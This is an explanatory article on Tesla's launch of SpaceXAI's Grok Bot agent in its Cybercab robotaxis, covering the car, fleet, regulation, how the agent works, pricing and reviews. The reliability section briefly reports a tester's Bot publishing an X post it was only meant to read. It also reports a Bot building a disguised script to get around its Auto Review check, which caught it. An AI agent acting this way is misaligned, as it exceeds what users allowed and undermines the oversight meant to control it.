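# The Grok Bot agent in Tesla's driverless Cybercab

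## The Cybercab, the Robotaxi service and Grok

In October 2026 Tesla switched on Grok Bot in the cars of its Robotaxi ride-hailing service, including the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Grok Bot is an AI agent made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Passengers can ask it aloud to do things in their own online accounts, such as adding an item to an Amazon cart or drafting an email.

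An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions in other software. Wilson (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi*, reported the agent's addition to the Cybercab on 14 October and described it as part of Tesla's attempt to set its service apart from ordinary ride-hailing. Tesla had put Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, into its customers' cars in July 2025, a few weeks after it began selling robotaxi rides. The Cybercab had been carrying the public for little more than a month when the agent was added.

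### The car

Tesla describes the cabin in a short manual for passengers, Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), which carries the date 4 September. There are two seats, and a passenger may take either. There is no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, and no glove box. One touchscreen does most of the work: passengers use it to open and close the doors, move the seats, set the temperature and volume, call Tesla's support staff, and play music or games. The window switches sit beneath it. (The windows do not open all the way, and nobody can turn the climate system off completely.)

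A Stop button is overhead between the two dome lights, near a cabin camera. The car also has a microphone and speakers, which Tesla describes mainly as a way to talk to a support representative. An orange mark at the top of the screen shows that the microphone is in use, and a green one shows that the camera is active.

Passengers cannot drive the Cybercab, but they can make it stop in three ways. Touching Pull Over on the screen or in the Robotaxi phone app makes the car look for a place at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. The Stop button, which Tesla reserves for emergencies, also makes the car pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. As a last resort, a passenger can pull the door lever. A gentle pull during a ride does not stop the car, but a full pull releases the door mechanically. The car then ends the trip and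 stops in its lane, though at high speed it might pull over instead.

Tesla does not mention Grok, or any way to operate the car by voice, in the guide. Tesla published the guide more than a month before the agent arrived, so it is not evidence of how the agent behaves. It does show that, before the agent, passengers controlled the cabin by touch and from their phones, and the microphone was there for calls and safety events.

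### From booking to drop-off

A customer orders a ride in the Robotaxi app by entering a destination inside the service area, reviewing the estimated fare and waiting time, and confirming. At launch, customers could not specifically request a Cybercab. According to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*, the car sent depends on party size and availability, so a customer in Austin might get a Cybercab or a Model Y, Tesla's ordinary electric SUV.

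The Cybercab pulls up with its front lightbar glowing in the color the app assigned to the ride, and the customer checks the license plate against the one in the app. Tesla's support pages say the car will wait seven minutes. When the car detects the phone of the person who booked, it opens a door automatically. Luggage goes in the trunk, which holds up to 220 pounds. The door closes once the passenger buckles up. When everyone is buckled in and the doors and trunk are shut, someone touches Start Ride. Tesla does not accept children under 13.

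During the ride, the screen shows the car's progress and expected arrival time, along with the apps for music and games. A passenger who wants to change the destination has to do so in the phone app. Tesla tells passengers to sit with their back against the seat and their feet flat on the floor, and to keep their seat belt fastened even when the car is stationary. One of the guide's pictures of how not to sit shows a rider leaning forward.

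On arrival, the car shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights. The passenger touches Open, collects anything in the trunk and finishes the trip in the app. The doors then close, and the car is free for its next customer.

Tesla saves climate and media settings in a passenger profile and applies them on later rides, even in a different car. For Tesla owners, the profile also includes some of their driver settings and media preferences. So the service already tied each trip to a known customer before the agent was introduced. The agent added access to accounts unrelated to Tesla.

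### How the service reached this point

Tesla opened the service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. It used only Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The Wikipedia article *Tesla Robotaxi* records that early riders documented cars driving on the wrong side of the road, braking for no reason and dropping people off in intersections, which drew the attention of federal regulators.

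Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. That day a passenger posted a video from a car without one, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, confirmed that such rides were open to the public. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* quotes him as describing "a few unsupervised vehicles" among a larger number that still had monitors, with the unsupervised share to rise over time. The name Robotaxi therefore still covers rides with and without a Tesla employee or driver on board. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver supervises every car because of California's rules.

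Texas requires less of a company before it starts. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, bars anyone from carrying passengers commercially in a car without a human driver unless they hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). Under this self-certification system, the company itself attests that its cars meet the conditions. Those conditions concern the vehicle and its driving. For example, the car must be registered and titled in Texas, carry liability insurance, and be able to obey traffic laws. TxDMV began taking applications in April 2026 and set 28 May as the start of enforcement, according to its announcement *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

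The state's leverage comes mostly after it has authorized a company. If the company's operation of its cars has caused serious bodily injury, or is likely to, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization. It must first notify the company and give it time to correct the problem, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Members of the public can file complaints online. None of this applies to automated cars in personal use, according to TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout* for police officers.

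The Cybercab launched three months after enforcement began. Tesla gave the first rides to influencers and loyal customers at an invitation-only event in Austin on the evening of 3 September 2026, and by the next day ordinary customers in the city could book a ride, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026). The cars were gold, with upward-swinging doors and no mirrors. Tesla had first shown the design almost two years earlier.

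For the next eleven weeks, Austin was the only place where the public could ride in a Cybercab. Dallas followed on 19 November. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists the other cities in the service as Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, which have only Model Ys, and also includes the supervised cars in the Bay Area. So when the agent went live in October, any Cybercab passengers using it were in Austin.

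### How many cars

Published figures for the fleet count different things. In October 2026 Tesla claimed to have more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin. The Texas registry of driverless vehicles held 319 Cybercabs for the whole state. A third figure, about 1,000, is an estimate of all Tesla's robotaxis, including Model Ys. The first two figures are consistent if almost every registered Cybercab was in Austin, as one would expect while Austin had the only Cybercab service. But the registry doesn't independently confirm Tesla's claim because, as Hale (2026) points out in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, Texas lets Tesla keep its own list.

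The number of Cybercabs on that list grew from 45 at the September launch, by Axios's count, to 573 at the end of October. It stayed there for over two weeks, until Tesla added 200 in a single batch on 17 November. That made 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys, or 1,507 cars, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the state's records. Tesla had passed Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, which had 1,321 cars on the Texas list. On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs, its largest daily batch so far, for a total of 1,107 Cybercabs.

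IT之家 warns that registration records do not show where a car operates or whether it has begun to carry passengers. A video from Dallas that month showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked together before the service there had opened. Hale compares the 1,107 registrations with the 518 separate Cybercabs that riders had logged by late November. Riders will have missed some, so 518 is better read as a minimum than as a count of the working fleet. The working fleet in late November was probably between the two figures, and Tesla has published nothing that narrows the range.

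Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla across the country. Musk had declared that Tesla had won after its robotaxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's did in one week of October. Dallas was Tesla's second-busiest city for rides without a monitor, which covered 608,130 miles there between 22 January and 18 October, according to the company's safety report.

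Based on these figures, the agent could have been available in at most a few hundred Cybercabs and several hundred Model Ys in October. The figures don't show how many passengers had the right subscription and tried the agent.

### Grok and its maker

Grok is a family of language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, and also the chatbot built on them. SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, makes Grok; IT之家's *特斯拉车机系统有望接入Grok Bot，打造移动AI工作站* (2026) gives both company names. Musk founded SpaceXAI and is also chief executive of Tesla, but the two companies are separate. Tesla builds the cars, runs the Robotaxi service and develops Full Self-Driving, the software that drives the cars. A passenger who speaks to Grok Bot in a Cybercab is using SpaceXAI's product inside Tesla's car, and may then use it in an account with a third company, such as Amazon.

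Tesla first offered Grok to its customers as a chatbot. From 12 July 2025 Tesla included it in new cars and offered it in older ones that had a suitable AMD processor, version 2025.26 of the car's software and an internet connection. It needed no separate subscription. Grok could not control the car, and eWeek's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot in Cars* contrasts it with older in-car voice assistants, which could carry out commands. A driver could ask Grok about history or the news, but could not have it set a route.

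That changed within months. By early 2026, when Tesla brought Grok to the Model 3 and Model Y in Australia, it could program the navigation system, suggest other routes and point out places nearby. Drivers could also ask it what a dashboard alert meant. The Australian car site WhichCar reported that it came with a choice of personalities, some for adults only. Grok was still mostly conversational, and everything it did took place inside the car.

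Grok Bot is a separate product that SpaceXAI released later, on 11 August 2026, as an early beta for people who paid for Grok or for the coding tool Cursor. It had no evident connection with cars. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes it as a set of "AI teammates" for office work that sign in to a customer's existing tools and complete jobs from start to finish. The first users accessed it from a desktop computer or an iPhone.

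In August, a user on X, Musk's social network, asked about managing the agent from the driver's seat, and IT之家 reported on 30 August that Tesla seemed to be preparing to build it into the car. The discussion at that point was about owners using it while driving. By mid-October, the agent was also in cars without steering wheels.

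## What went live in October 2026, and how it is known

On the weekend of 10 and 11 October 2026, Yun-Ta Tsai, an AI engineer at Tesla, announced on X that Grok Bot was available in every Cybercab and in the Model Y robotaxis. A few hours later, the official Robotaxi account invited passengers to try it. The journalist Sawyer Merritt used it during a ride in Austin to add a cleaning product to an Amazon cart. Most of what is publicly known about the launch comes from these few posts. The fullest account of them is *Tesla convierte sus robotaxis en oficinas y tiendas portátiles* (2026), which Tribuna, a newspaper in Sonora, Mexico, published on 12 October.

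### Owners' cars came first

The earliest report of Grok in the Robotaxi service came on the morning of 3 September, hours before the Cybercab launch event. Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that follows Tesla closely, posted that Grok was coming to Robotaxi. *Grok AI Is Coming to Tesla Robotaxi* (2026), published by Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop that also publishes news, called the post a confirmation. It added that neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI had made a statement and that there was no launch date.

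The post was about Grok, which Basenor took to mean the chatbot. Basenor guessed that passengers would use it to ask about their trip's progress or change their destination, and did not mention shopping or email. So the post is some evidence of a plan to put Grok in robotaxis, but says little about the agent.

It is unclear whether the Cybercab had the chatbot before it had the agent. Tribuna reports that the car had voice functions for the cabin from September and that Grok Bot was added to them. Tesla's rider guide of 4 September does not mention these functions. Tesla could have added them later that month, or Tribuna could have confused the Cybercab with the cars Tesla sells.

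In those cars, Grok had already gone from a talking companion to an in-car controller with Tesla's 2026 summer update, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company.

SpaceXAI first built Grok Bot for its own staff. Within an hour of the beta release in August, Musk promised a wider rollout, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Public Beta Is Live* (2026). Some Tesla owners seem to have had the agent before its official launch in cars. *Groq Bot被引入特斯拉，这是Agent与车结合的样子*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, mentions early access a few weeks beforehand, which would fit the hints IT之家 found at the end of August.

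The official launch in owners' cars was on Tuesday 22 September. That day, The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026) listed ordering coffee, managing a calendar, placing a DoorDash order and preparing work documents among the tasks subscribers could request. 华尔街见闻 described a typical case in which the owner gets in, asks Grok to order a coffee, and picks it up after Full Self-Driving drives to the shop.

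Jin (2026), in *Grok Bot появился в Tesla*, reported the next day that the agent worked through the cars' existing voice interface and was available only to subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, the most expensive consumer plan. Kurfürst (2026), in *Do vozů Tesla přichází Grok Bot*, also dates the official release to that Tuesday. These reports appeared in four countries within a few days and probably all rely on the same announcement. Their agreement makes the date fairly certain but is weak evidence of how well the agent worked.

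### The launch weekend

Tsai is on what Tesla calls its Super Intelligence team. According to Victor (2026), in *Engenheiro da Tesla revela que Grok programou câmera traseira do Cybercab*, he said in early October that a later update would bring Grok Bot access to the Cybercab.

On Friday 9 October, an X user called Dirty Tesla complained that passengers could not use their own profiles in the Cybercab. Tsai promised a quick fix. Tribuna reports that Tesla tested the fix for two days and then released it to the whole fleet. Tribuna treats the fix and the arrival of the agent as one update. Tsai's earlier remark about Grok Bot may have been part of this exchange, since Victor gives no exact date for the remark.

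The two may have arrived together because Grok Bot acts in a particular person's accounts, so the car has to identify whose accounts to use. If it treated every passenger as an anonymous guest, it could still answer general questions, but it couldn't add anything to a passenger's Amazon cart. Tribuna does not specify which profile had failed. It could have been the Tesla profile or the passenger's Grok login.

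Tsai wrote, in a post that Tribuna prints in Spanish, that the agent was available in all Cybercabs and the rest of the Model Y fleet. "The rest" could mean that some Model Y robotaxis already had the agent, or that the other cars in the service are Model Ys. Tsai also asked people how the agent helped them and what needed improving, so Tesla evidently did not consider it finished.

The Robotaxi account posted a shorter message telling people to talk directly to "your" Grok bot in a Robotaxi. The word "your" suggests that passengers bring an agent they already have. Because the account is official, the message shows that Tesla was offering the feature to passengers. But it did not mention the Cybercab or the number of cars involved, so the claim that every Cybercab had the agent rests on Tsai's post.

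Musk then shared the public demonstration on X. His post brought the feature more attention, but it is not independent evidence, because he runs both Tesla and SpaceXAI.

The day of Tsai's post is uncertain. Tribuna gives it as "Saturday 11 October", but the 11th was a Sunday. Two days of testing after Friday's complaint would suggest Sunday. But a post from Saturday evening in Texas would be dated Sunday in Universal Time, which could explain the mismatch. Either way, the agent was live by the time Tribuna's article appeared on Monday.

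### Merritt's Amazon cart

Merritt's ride is the only publicly reported trial of the agent in a robotaxi. Tribuna, which describes him as a specialist journalist, says he checked that the feature worked by adding a cleaning product to his Amazon account during the trip. It does not say whether he was in a Cybercab or a Model Y, so the trial cannot be counted as a direct test in a Cybercab, though this makes little practical difference if Tsai was right that both had the agent.

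For the request to succeed, the system had to understand Merritt's speech, connect the ride to his Amazon account, choose a product and change the contents of the cart. This is good evidence that the agent can reach and alter a passenger's outside account, which a chatbot that only answered questions could not do.

Adding an item to a cart is also about the least risky change one can make in a shopping account, because no money is spent and the customer can remove the item later. Buying it would have required choosing a delivery address and a payment method, and Tribuna does not report that Merritt went that far. The trial therefore does not show whether the agent can complete a purchase from a robotaxi, or what it would ask the passenger first.

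It is also a single success. Tribuna does not say how many attempts Merritt made, how long the request took or whether the agent picked the product he wanted. Even a fairly unreliable agent would sometimes succeed, and people are more likely to share the successes. A longer job, such as finding a free evening in a calendar, booking a restaurant and writing to a friend about it, would be a harder test because a mistake at one step can make the next one fail.

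### Where the reports disagree

Wilson wrote on 14 October that Tesla had not yet said which tasks the agent could do, and suggested productivity tools, entertainment and smart-home controls as possibilities. Two days earlier, Tribuna had listed adding items to an Amazon cart, drafting emails, scheduling appointments and ordering coffee.

Wilson can be right that Tesla had not published a list of tasks for robotaxi passengers, and Tribuna can still be right about what the agent does. Neither Tsai's post nor the Robotaxi account's message, as Tribuna prints them, mentions any specific tasks. Tribuna gives the list in its own words, and much of it resembles what other outlets had reported about owners' cars in September. Since the agent is the same product in both, the other tasks probably work in a robotaxi too, but the Amazon cart is the only one that anyone has reported trying there.

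Wilson says Tesla had not addressed data privacy or unauthorized voice commands, whereas Tribuna reports that the car signs passengers out automatically when they leave. Automatic sign-out would solve part of the privacy problem, but it would not stop someone else in the cabin from giving the agent an order.

The September reports describe the feature's release in owners' cars nearly three weeks before the robotaxi launch. Tribuna therefore seems mistaken in reporting doubt about whether Tesla will extend it to privately owned cars or keep it for robotaxis.

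Tribuna's chronology suggests how this happened. SpaceXAI released Grok Bot in August, and it officially arrived in owners' Teslas on 22 September. Tribuna gives 22 September as the product's debut for SuperGrok Heavy users, apparently without realizing that the date referred to cars.

This is a reason for some caution about Tribuna's other details, particularly the story of the complaint and the two-day fix. Tribuna's central claim is better supported, because Wilson also reports that the Cybercab and the wider Robotaxi service had the agent. But both articles cite Tsai, so they are not fully independent.

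### After the launch

Later in October, Tesla also gave Cybercab passengers in Austin a live view from the rear camera, shown in a strip along the top of the screen, and a quiet mode that darkens the display for anyone who wants to rest. Victor reports that Tesla published no release notes for either. Passengers noticed and posted about them, and a Tesla interface engineer explained on X how to switch between cameras and hide the picture.

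News of Grok Bot had spread in much the same way, through an engineer's post and a passenger's demonstration. Given how Tesla handles new Cybercab features, the lack of formal documentation is not a strong reason to doubt the launch happened, but it makes it hard to tell what Tesla has changed since.

Tsai also said Grok had helped program the camera view. This refers to Tesla's engineers using Grok to write software, so it does not show whether the agent for passengers works.

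There seem to be no public reports up to early December of a second trial of Grok Bot in a robotaxi, or of any announced fix or extension. Tsai's announcement came more than five weeks before the Cybercab service opened in Dallas. If Tesla enables the agent across the fleet through software, the Dallas cars should have it too, but that is an inference from the October post.

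## How Grok Bot carries out a request

Grok Bot works on a computer in a data center, not in the car. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware and has its own browser, files and command line. The user signs in to services such as email on that machine, and the agent works in those accounts. According to SpaceXAI, the main difference from earlier AI tools is that the agent does the job in the service itself, keeps working when the user steps away, and comes back when it has finished or needs approval.

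So the car may need to supply little more than a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. In Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, the company describes its desktop and phone apps as "thin clients" for chatting, reviewing work and approving actions. The car is probably another one, but the product's documentation barely acknowledges it. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November, lists computers, phones, X and the workplace chat service Slack as places to talk to Grok Bot, and leaves out Teslas. (SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, is the newer name of SpaceXAI. Smith (2026), in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, was already using it in mid-October.)

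Closing the app or switching off the phone doesn't stop a job in progress, according to SpaceXSI. If the car works the same way, the agent would carry on with a job after the passenger got out.

Cursor's name appears throughout the documentation because the company developed Grok Bot jointly with SpaceXAI. 龙玥's *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI* summarizes reporting by The Information that Cursor staff began testing Grok Bot in late June under the codename "Sand". SpaceX had agreed that month to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Grok Bot still runs in Cursor's cloud and requires a Cursor account, which the user can link to a Grok subscription. A robotaxi passenger may therefore need logins for a Tesla profile, a Grok account, a Cursor account, and the shop or email service.

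### Bots that share a computer

SpaceXAI calls each agent a Bot. A user can create several, each with its own name, job and conversation, and they can pass work to one another. In one of the company's examples, an engineering Bot reproduces a software fault, files a report and passes the repair to a debugging Bot. In another common arrangement, a "chief of staff" Bot takes the user's requests and distributes them to specialists.

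*特斯拉北美车机上线Grok Bot，开车就能语音下单买咖啡、发邮件* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch in owners' cars, describes the same arrangement there. A driver can ask the chief of staff to write and send an email, add a calendar entry or review a file. A separate Bot handles shopping.

Each Bot keeps a record of the user's lasting preferences and summaries of its earlier work. A user's Bots share a few basic facts, such as the user's name and time zone, but not their conversations. They also work on the same virtual machine, so a login on it is available to all of them. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises users not to rely on memory for facts that change, and to have the Bot look them up again before an important decision.

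A user can also demonstrate a task in the browser for up to ten minutes. The Bot turns the recording into draft instructions, which it can later follow on a schedule. SpaceXAI's designers wrote in *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) that they wanted an agent that "persists beyond any one session", unlike a chatbot that stops when the conversation ends.

Anyone can also publish a Bot as a template, and users who add it get a copy of its instructions without the author's logins or history. One template, Matt's *Tesla Bot*, lets owners control a Tesla's climate, locks, charging and navigation from a chat. SpaceXAI labels it as third-party, and it is unrelated to the feature Tesla launched. For most models, setup also involves tapping a key card at the car, so a robotaxi passenger probably couldn't use it to take control of a Cybercab.

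When a feature called Auto Review is on, a separate AI model checks each of the agent's actions before it runs and decides whether to involve the user. Users can also add rules, such as always asking before sending an email. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains that when the agent asks for approval, the user sees the proposed action and can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. For passwords, verification codes and payment confirmations, the agent should hand over control of its computer so that the user can complete the step.

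SpaceXAI published much less of this at launch. On 12 August, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) reported that the company had not documented approval policies, action logs or the handling of logins, among other things. The later pages cover many of these topics for people at a desk, but do not explain how an approval or a handover works in a car.

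### Connectors and websites

Grok can reach someone's account in two ways. One is a connector, which exchanges data directly with a service through an interface made for other software. The user signs in once to grant access. For Grok Bot, Cursor keeps the resulting digital key on its own servers, so the agent can use the connection without receiving the key.

The other way is to use the service's website. Grok Bot opens the site in its cloud browser and clicks and types as a person would, so it can work with services that offer no connector. In Latent Space's *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, a reviewer used this method with Freshdesk, a customer-support service. After the reviewer signed in through the cloud browser, a Bot could check for new support requests every fifteen minutes.

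Cursor and SpaceXSI both recommend using a connector when one exists. A website can change its layout, end the login session or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Some sites also block traffic from data centers. In these cases, the agent has to hand the step to the user.

The Grok chatbot can use connectors without Grok Bot. In May 2026, it gained links to Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Notion and the code-hosting site GitHub. These came with every plan, including the free one, according to Basenor's *Grok Now Connects to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, GitHub & Notion*. Users could also access them by voice from 10 August, the day before Grok Bot's release, according to Basenor's *Grok Voice Connector*.

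Tesla then brought connectors and Grok Bot to its customers' cars on the same day in September, which has caused some confusion about what the agent does. Bailey (2026) explains in *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox* that connectors give Grok access to email, calendars and files, while Grok Bot is a separate mode for errands with several steps. An owner who asks Grok to summarize unread email may not be using the agent.

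Reports of the in-car tasks rarely specify the route, so most of the following is inference.

| Task reported in Tesla cars | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or drafting email | Connector, with or without Grok Bot | Grok has a Gmail connector, and owners can set it up for the car |
| Managing a calendar | Connector, with or without Grok Bot | Grok has a Google Calendar connector |
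| Preparing documents | Unknown | Grok has connectors for Google Drive and Notion, but Grok Bot can also create files on its own computer |
| Adding an item to an Amazon cart | Grok Bot, probably through Amazon's website | Reports of the car feature mention no Amazon connector |
| Ordering coffee or a DoorDash delivery | Grok Bot, by an unknown route | Reports describe the result and not the method |

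凤凰网 reports that in owners' cars, a shopping Bot can also buy the items in an Amazon cart using the payment details saved there. The article doesn't describe anyone completing such a purchase.

### Ordering the usual coffee

No one has published a technical account of how a Tesla carries out a passenger's request such as "Order my usual coffee for pickup," but the documentation and the reports from owners' cars cover several of the steps.

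The passenger first has to activate Grok. In an owner's car, this means touching the Grok app on the screen, holding down the microphone button on the steering wheel, or saying "Hey, Grok". A Cybercab has no steering wheel, which leaves the screen and the spoken phrase, and Tesla has not documented which of them works there.

The car then sends the request to SpaceXAI. Before the agent arrived, Tesla wrote on its support page *Grok* that SpaceXAI processed these conversations.

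Next, Grok has to recognize the request as a job for the agent. 华尔街见闻 reports that the agent has no app of its own in the car, so presumably Grok's voice mode interprets the request and passes it to one of the user's Bots. Neither company has explained how Grok makes that choice, or whether the passenger has to ask for the Bot by name.

The agent must then work out what "usual" means. It could find the answer in its record of the user's preferences or in the coffee shop's list of past orders. If it has neither, it should ask the user. This step is also inferred, but *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs*, by a software user who writes as VelvetShark, gives a good example from outside the car. VelvetShark typed "find me a place to fix jewelry". The chief-of-staff Bot expanded this into a full brief for a research Bot, adding the user's neighborhood and a preference for established, owner-run shops,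 and the research Bot returned four ranked shops with their opening hours. Those added details came from a large collection of personal notes that VelvetShark had copied to the agent's computer. A new user's Bot would have far less information to draw on.

To place the order, the agent repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. On a coffee chain's website, it might open the list of branches, pick one, add the drink, select pickup and go to the checkout. With a connector, it would send the same choices as a few structured requests. The documentation supports this general pattern, but the exact steps are a guess. The choice of branch is also a guess, because nobody has reported whether the agent receives a robotaxi's location or destination.

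Payment is the least certain part. SpaceXSI tells users to expect to be given control of the agent's computer when a payment needs confirming. Cursor also describes a vault from which the agent can fill in a stored card without having access to the number. A coffee account with a prepaid balance might require neither the passenger's confirmation nor a stored card. If the passenger had to take over, they would probably use the phone app, since no report mentions a view of the agent's computer on the car's screen.

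Early tests in owners' cars showed roughly how Grok completes an order, according to 凤凰网. A driver using Full Self-Driving in a city asked for their regular iced coffee from a nearby Starbucks. Grok set a route to the shop, confirmed the drink and the price, and then submitted the order. The coffee was on the pickup counter when the car arrived. 凤凰网 does not make clear whether the driver had to answer "yes" before Grok placed the order. The confirmation was probably spoken, as the agent runs in voice mode.

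That demonstration is the best evidence for the coffee order, but it took place in a car whose owner could let Grok set the destination, and no one has reported ordering a coffee while riding in a robotaxi.

### Who can use it

SpaceXAI first released Grok Bot only to customers on its most expensive plans, which on 11 August were SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Ten days later it added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the rest of the Cursor Teams plans (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026).

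Ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro subscribers had access by late September, according to a revised version of SpaceXAI's launch page that the blogger Michael Tsai (not the Tesla engineer Yun-Ta Tsai) quotes in *Grok Bot* (2026). 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans* reports that the app also reached Android phones and the iPad that month.

Tesla at first required a SuperGrok Heavy subscription to use the agent in owners' cars, so some people could use Grok Bot on their phone but not in their car. Kurfürst gives the subscription's price as about 6,400 Czech crowns a month, or roughly $300. Tesla said it would accept other plans later, according to 凤凰网. Connectors were open to everyone from the start.

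On 12 October, just after the robotaxi launch weekend, SpaceXSI began selling new customers a single package, the X Subscription, which combines Grok, Cursor and the paid version of X. GadgetBond's *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan* (2026) lists five levels, from a free plan to Ultra at $200 a month. Grok Bot comes with the top three, starting with Premium at $30. Existing SuperGrok subscribers can switch or keep their current plan, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026).

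This makes it hard to state a current price for using the agent in a Tesla. Someone who already had SuperGrok Heavy can presumably keep using it. For a new customer, the nearest equivalent looks like Ultra, at $200. Tesla does not appear to have announced that either Ultra or the cheaper Premium plan meets its condition for using the agent.

It is also unclear whether the subscription requirement applies in robotaxis. Neither company seems to have addressed this, and Tribuna's account of Merritt's trial doesn't give his subscription plan. The simplest assumption is that a passenger needs the same subscription as an owner, because both use the same product through their own Grok account, and Tesla's invitation was to talk to "your" bot. Tesla may have relaxed the rule for taxi customers, since a $200 or $300 subscription would exclude most of them. Even then, the agent couldn't do much during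 a short ride unless the passenger's account was already signed in to the right services.

### The model and how well it works

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and promoted it more for coding and agent work than for conversation. The company trained the model alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August. Musk had promised a wider rollout after that release and some basic fixes to the beta.

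The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 five points above Grok 4.5 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. According to a passage Michael Tsai quotes, that put SpaceXAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic at the time. The index measures the model on its own, so an agent built around a high-scoring model can still fail at a login page.

Grok 4.6 may not be the model that handles a particular passenger's request. VelvetShark named it as Grok Bot's model in September, but by November SpaceXSI was telling users that Grok Bot picks a model for each task, either one of SpaceXSI's own or another company's, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Users can't choose the model or find out which one handled a request.

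VelvetShark's test is the most detailed independent evidence of how well the agent performs. Over five days, the tester moved a real workload from OpenClaw, another agent program, to Grok Bot and logged 67 jobs whose outcomes could be checked. Grok Bot finished 40 alone, about 60%, and another 14 after the tester helped. Five were only partly finished, and eight failed or were cancelled.

Some of the failures could easily happen during a ride. X blocked the agent's login because the request came from a data center, even though X and Grok Bot belong to the same company. The tester solved this by routing the agent's traffic through a home computer, which took about twenty minutes to set up. A Bot that was supposed to read a post on X published one instead, and the post stayed up for a few minutes. But when a data service broke during a job, the research Bot reported the problem and didn't invent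 the missing numbers.

Auto Review stopped about ten jobs, and the tester thought each stop was correct. In one case, it detected a Bot assembling a disguised script to get around the review.

Latent Space's reviewer used Grok Bot for five days and liked how little setup it needed. The reviewer found it most useful for administration, summaries, news searches and managing projects, but it did not replace their main programming tools. Unrelated tasks pile up in a Bot's single continuing conversation, which makes it harder to tell which earlier instructions still apply.

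Both reviewers are technically skilled and worked from a computer, where they could watch the agent and correct it. Neither tested spoken requests in a moving car. The published praise from SpaceXAI's own staff is even weaker evidence, as are the early posts on X. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* found it unsurprising that users with early access gave glowing reviews there.

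A coffee order is simpler than much of what VelvetShark tried, so the agent might succeed at it more than 60% of the time. But the order has to go through within a few minutes, which leaves no time for a twenty-minute repair, and there are no published figures on how quickly or how often the agent can place one. VelvetShark kept using Grok Bot for research and routine office work, but decided not to give it any job that involved money.

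## What separates an agent from a voice assistant

SpaceXAI sells Grok Bot as an agent, but the press has used several names for it. Wilson calls it a digital assistant, Tribuna a variant of Tesla's AI assistant, and Kurfürst an agentic layer on top of the Grok chatbot. Tesla describes Grok itself as an "AI companion".

The companies that build agents don't agree on a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and choose how to use its tools. A program that followed a fixed script to reorder the same coffee every morning could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Whether Grok Bot counts as an agent therefore depends partly on the definition and partly on how it works.

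### Definitions from research

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven earlier definitions, the oldest from a 1995 textbook. They describe agents as systems that can take increasingly complex and consequential action toward goals, in several domains, with limited outside control. They grade four properties from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the system can act without direction. At 0 it does only what its user dictates, and at 5 it needs no oversight at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted this scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.
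- Efficacy combines how much the system can change with how much its surroundings matter. Limited power over physical objects scores 3, the same as moderate power that works only through people.
- Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. At 5 it can also set goals of its own.
- Generality is the range of tasks, from a single game to everything people do with their minds.

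They then scored some real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

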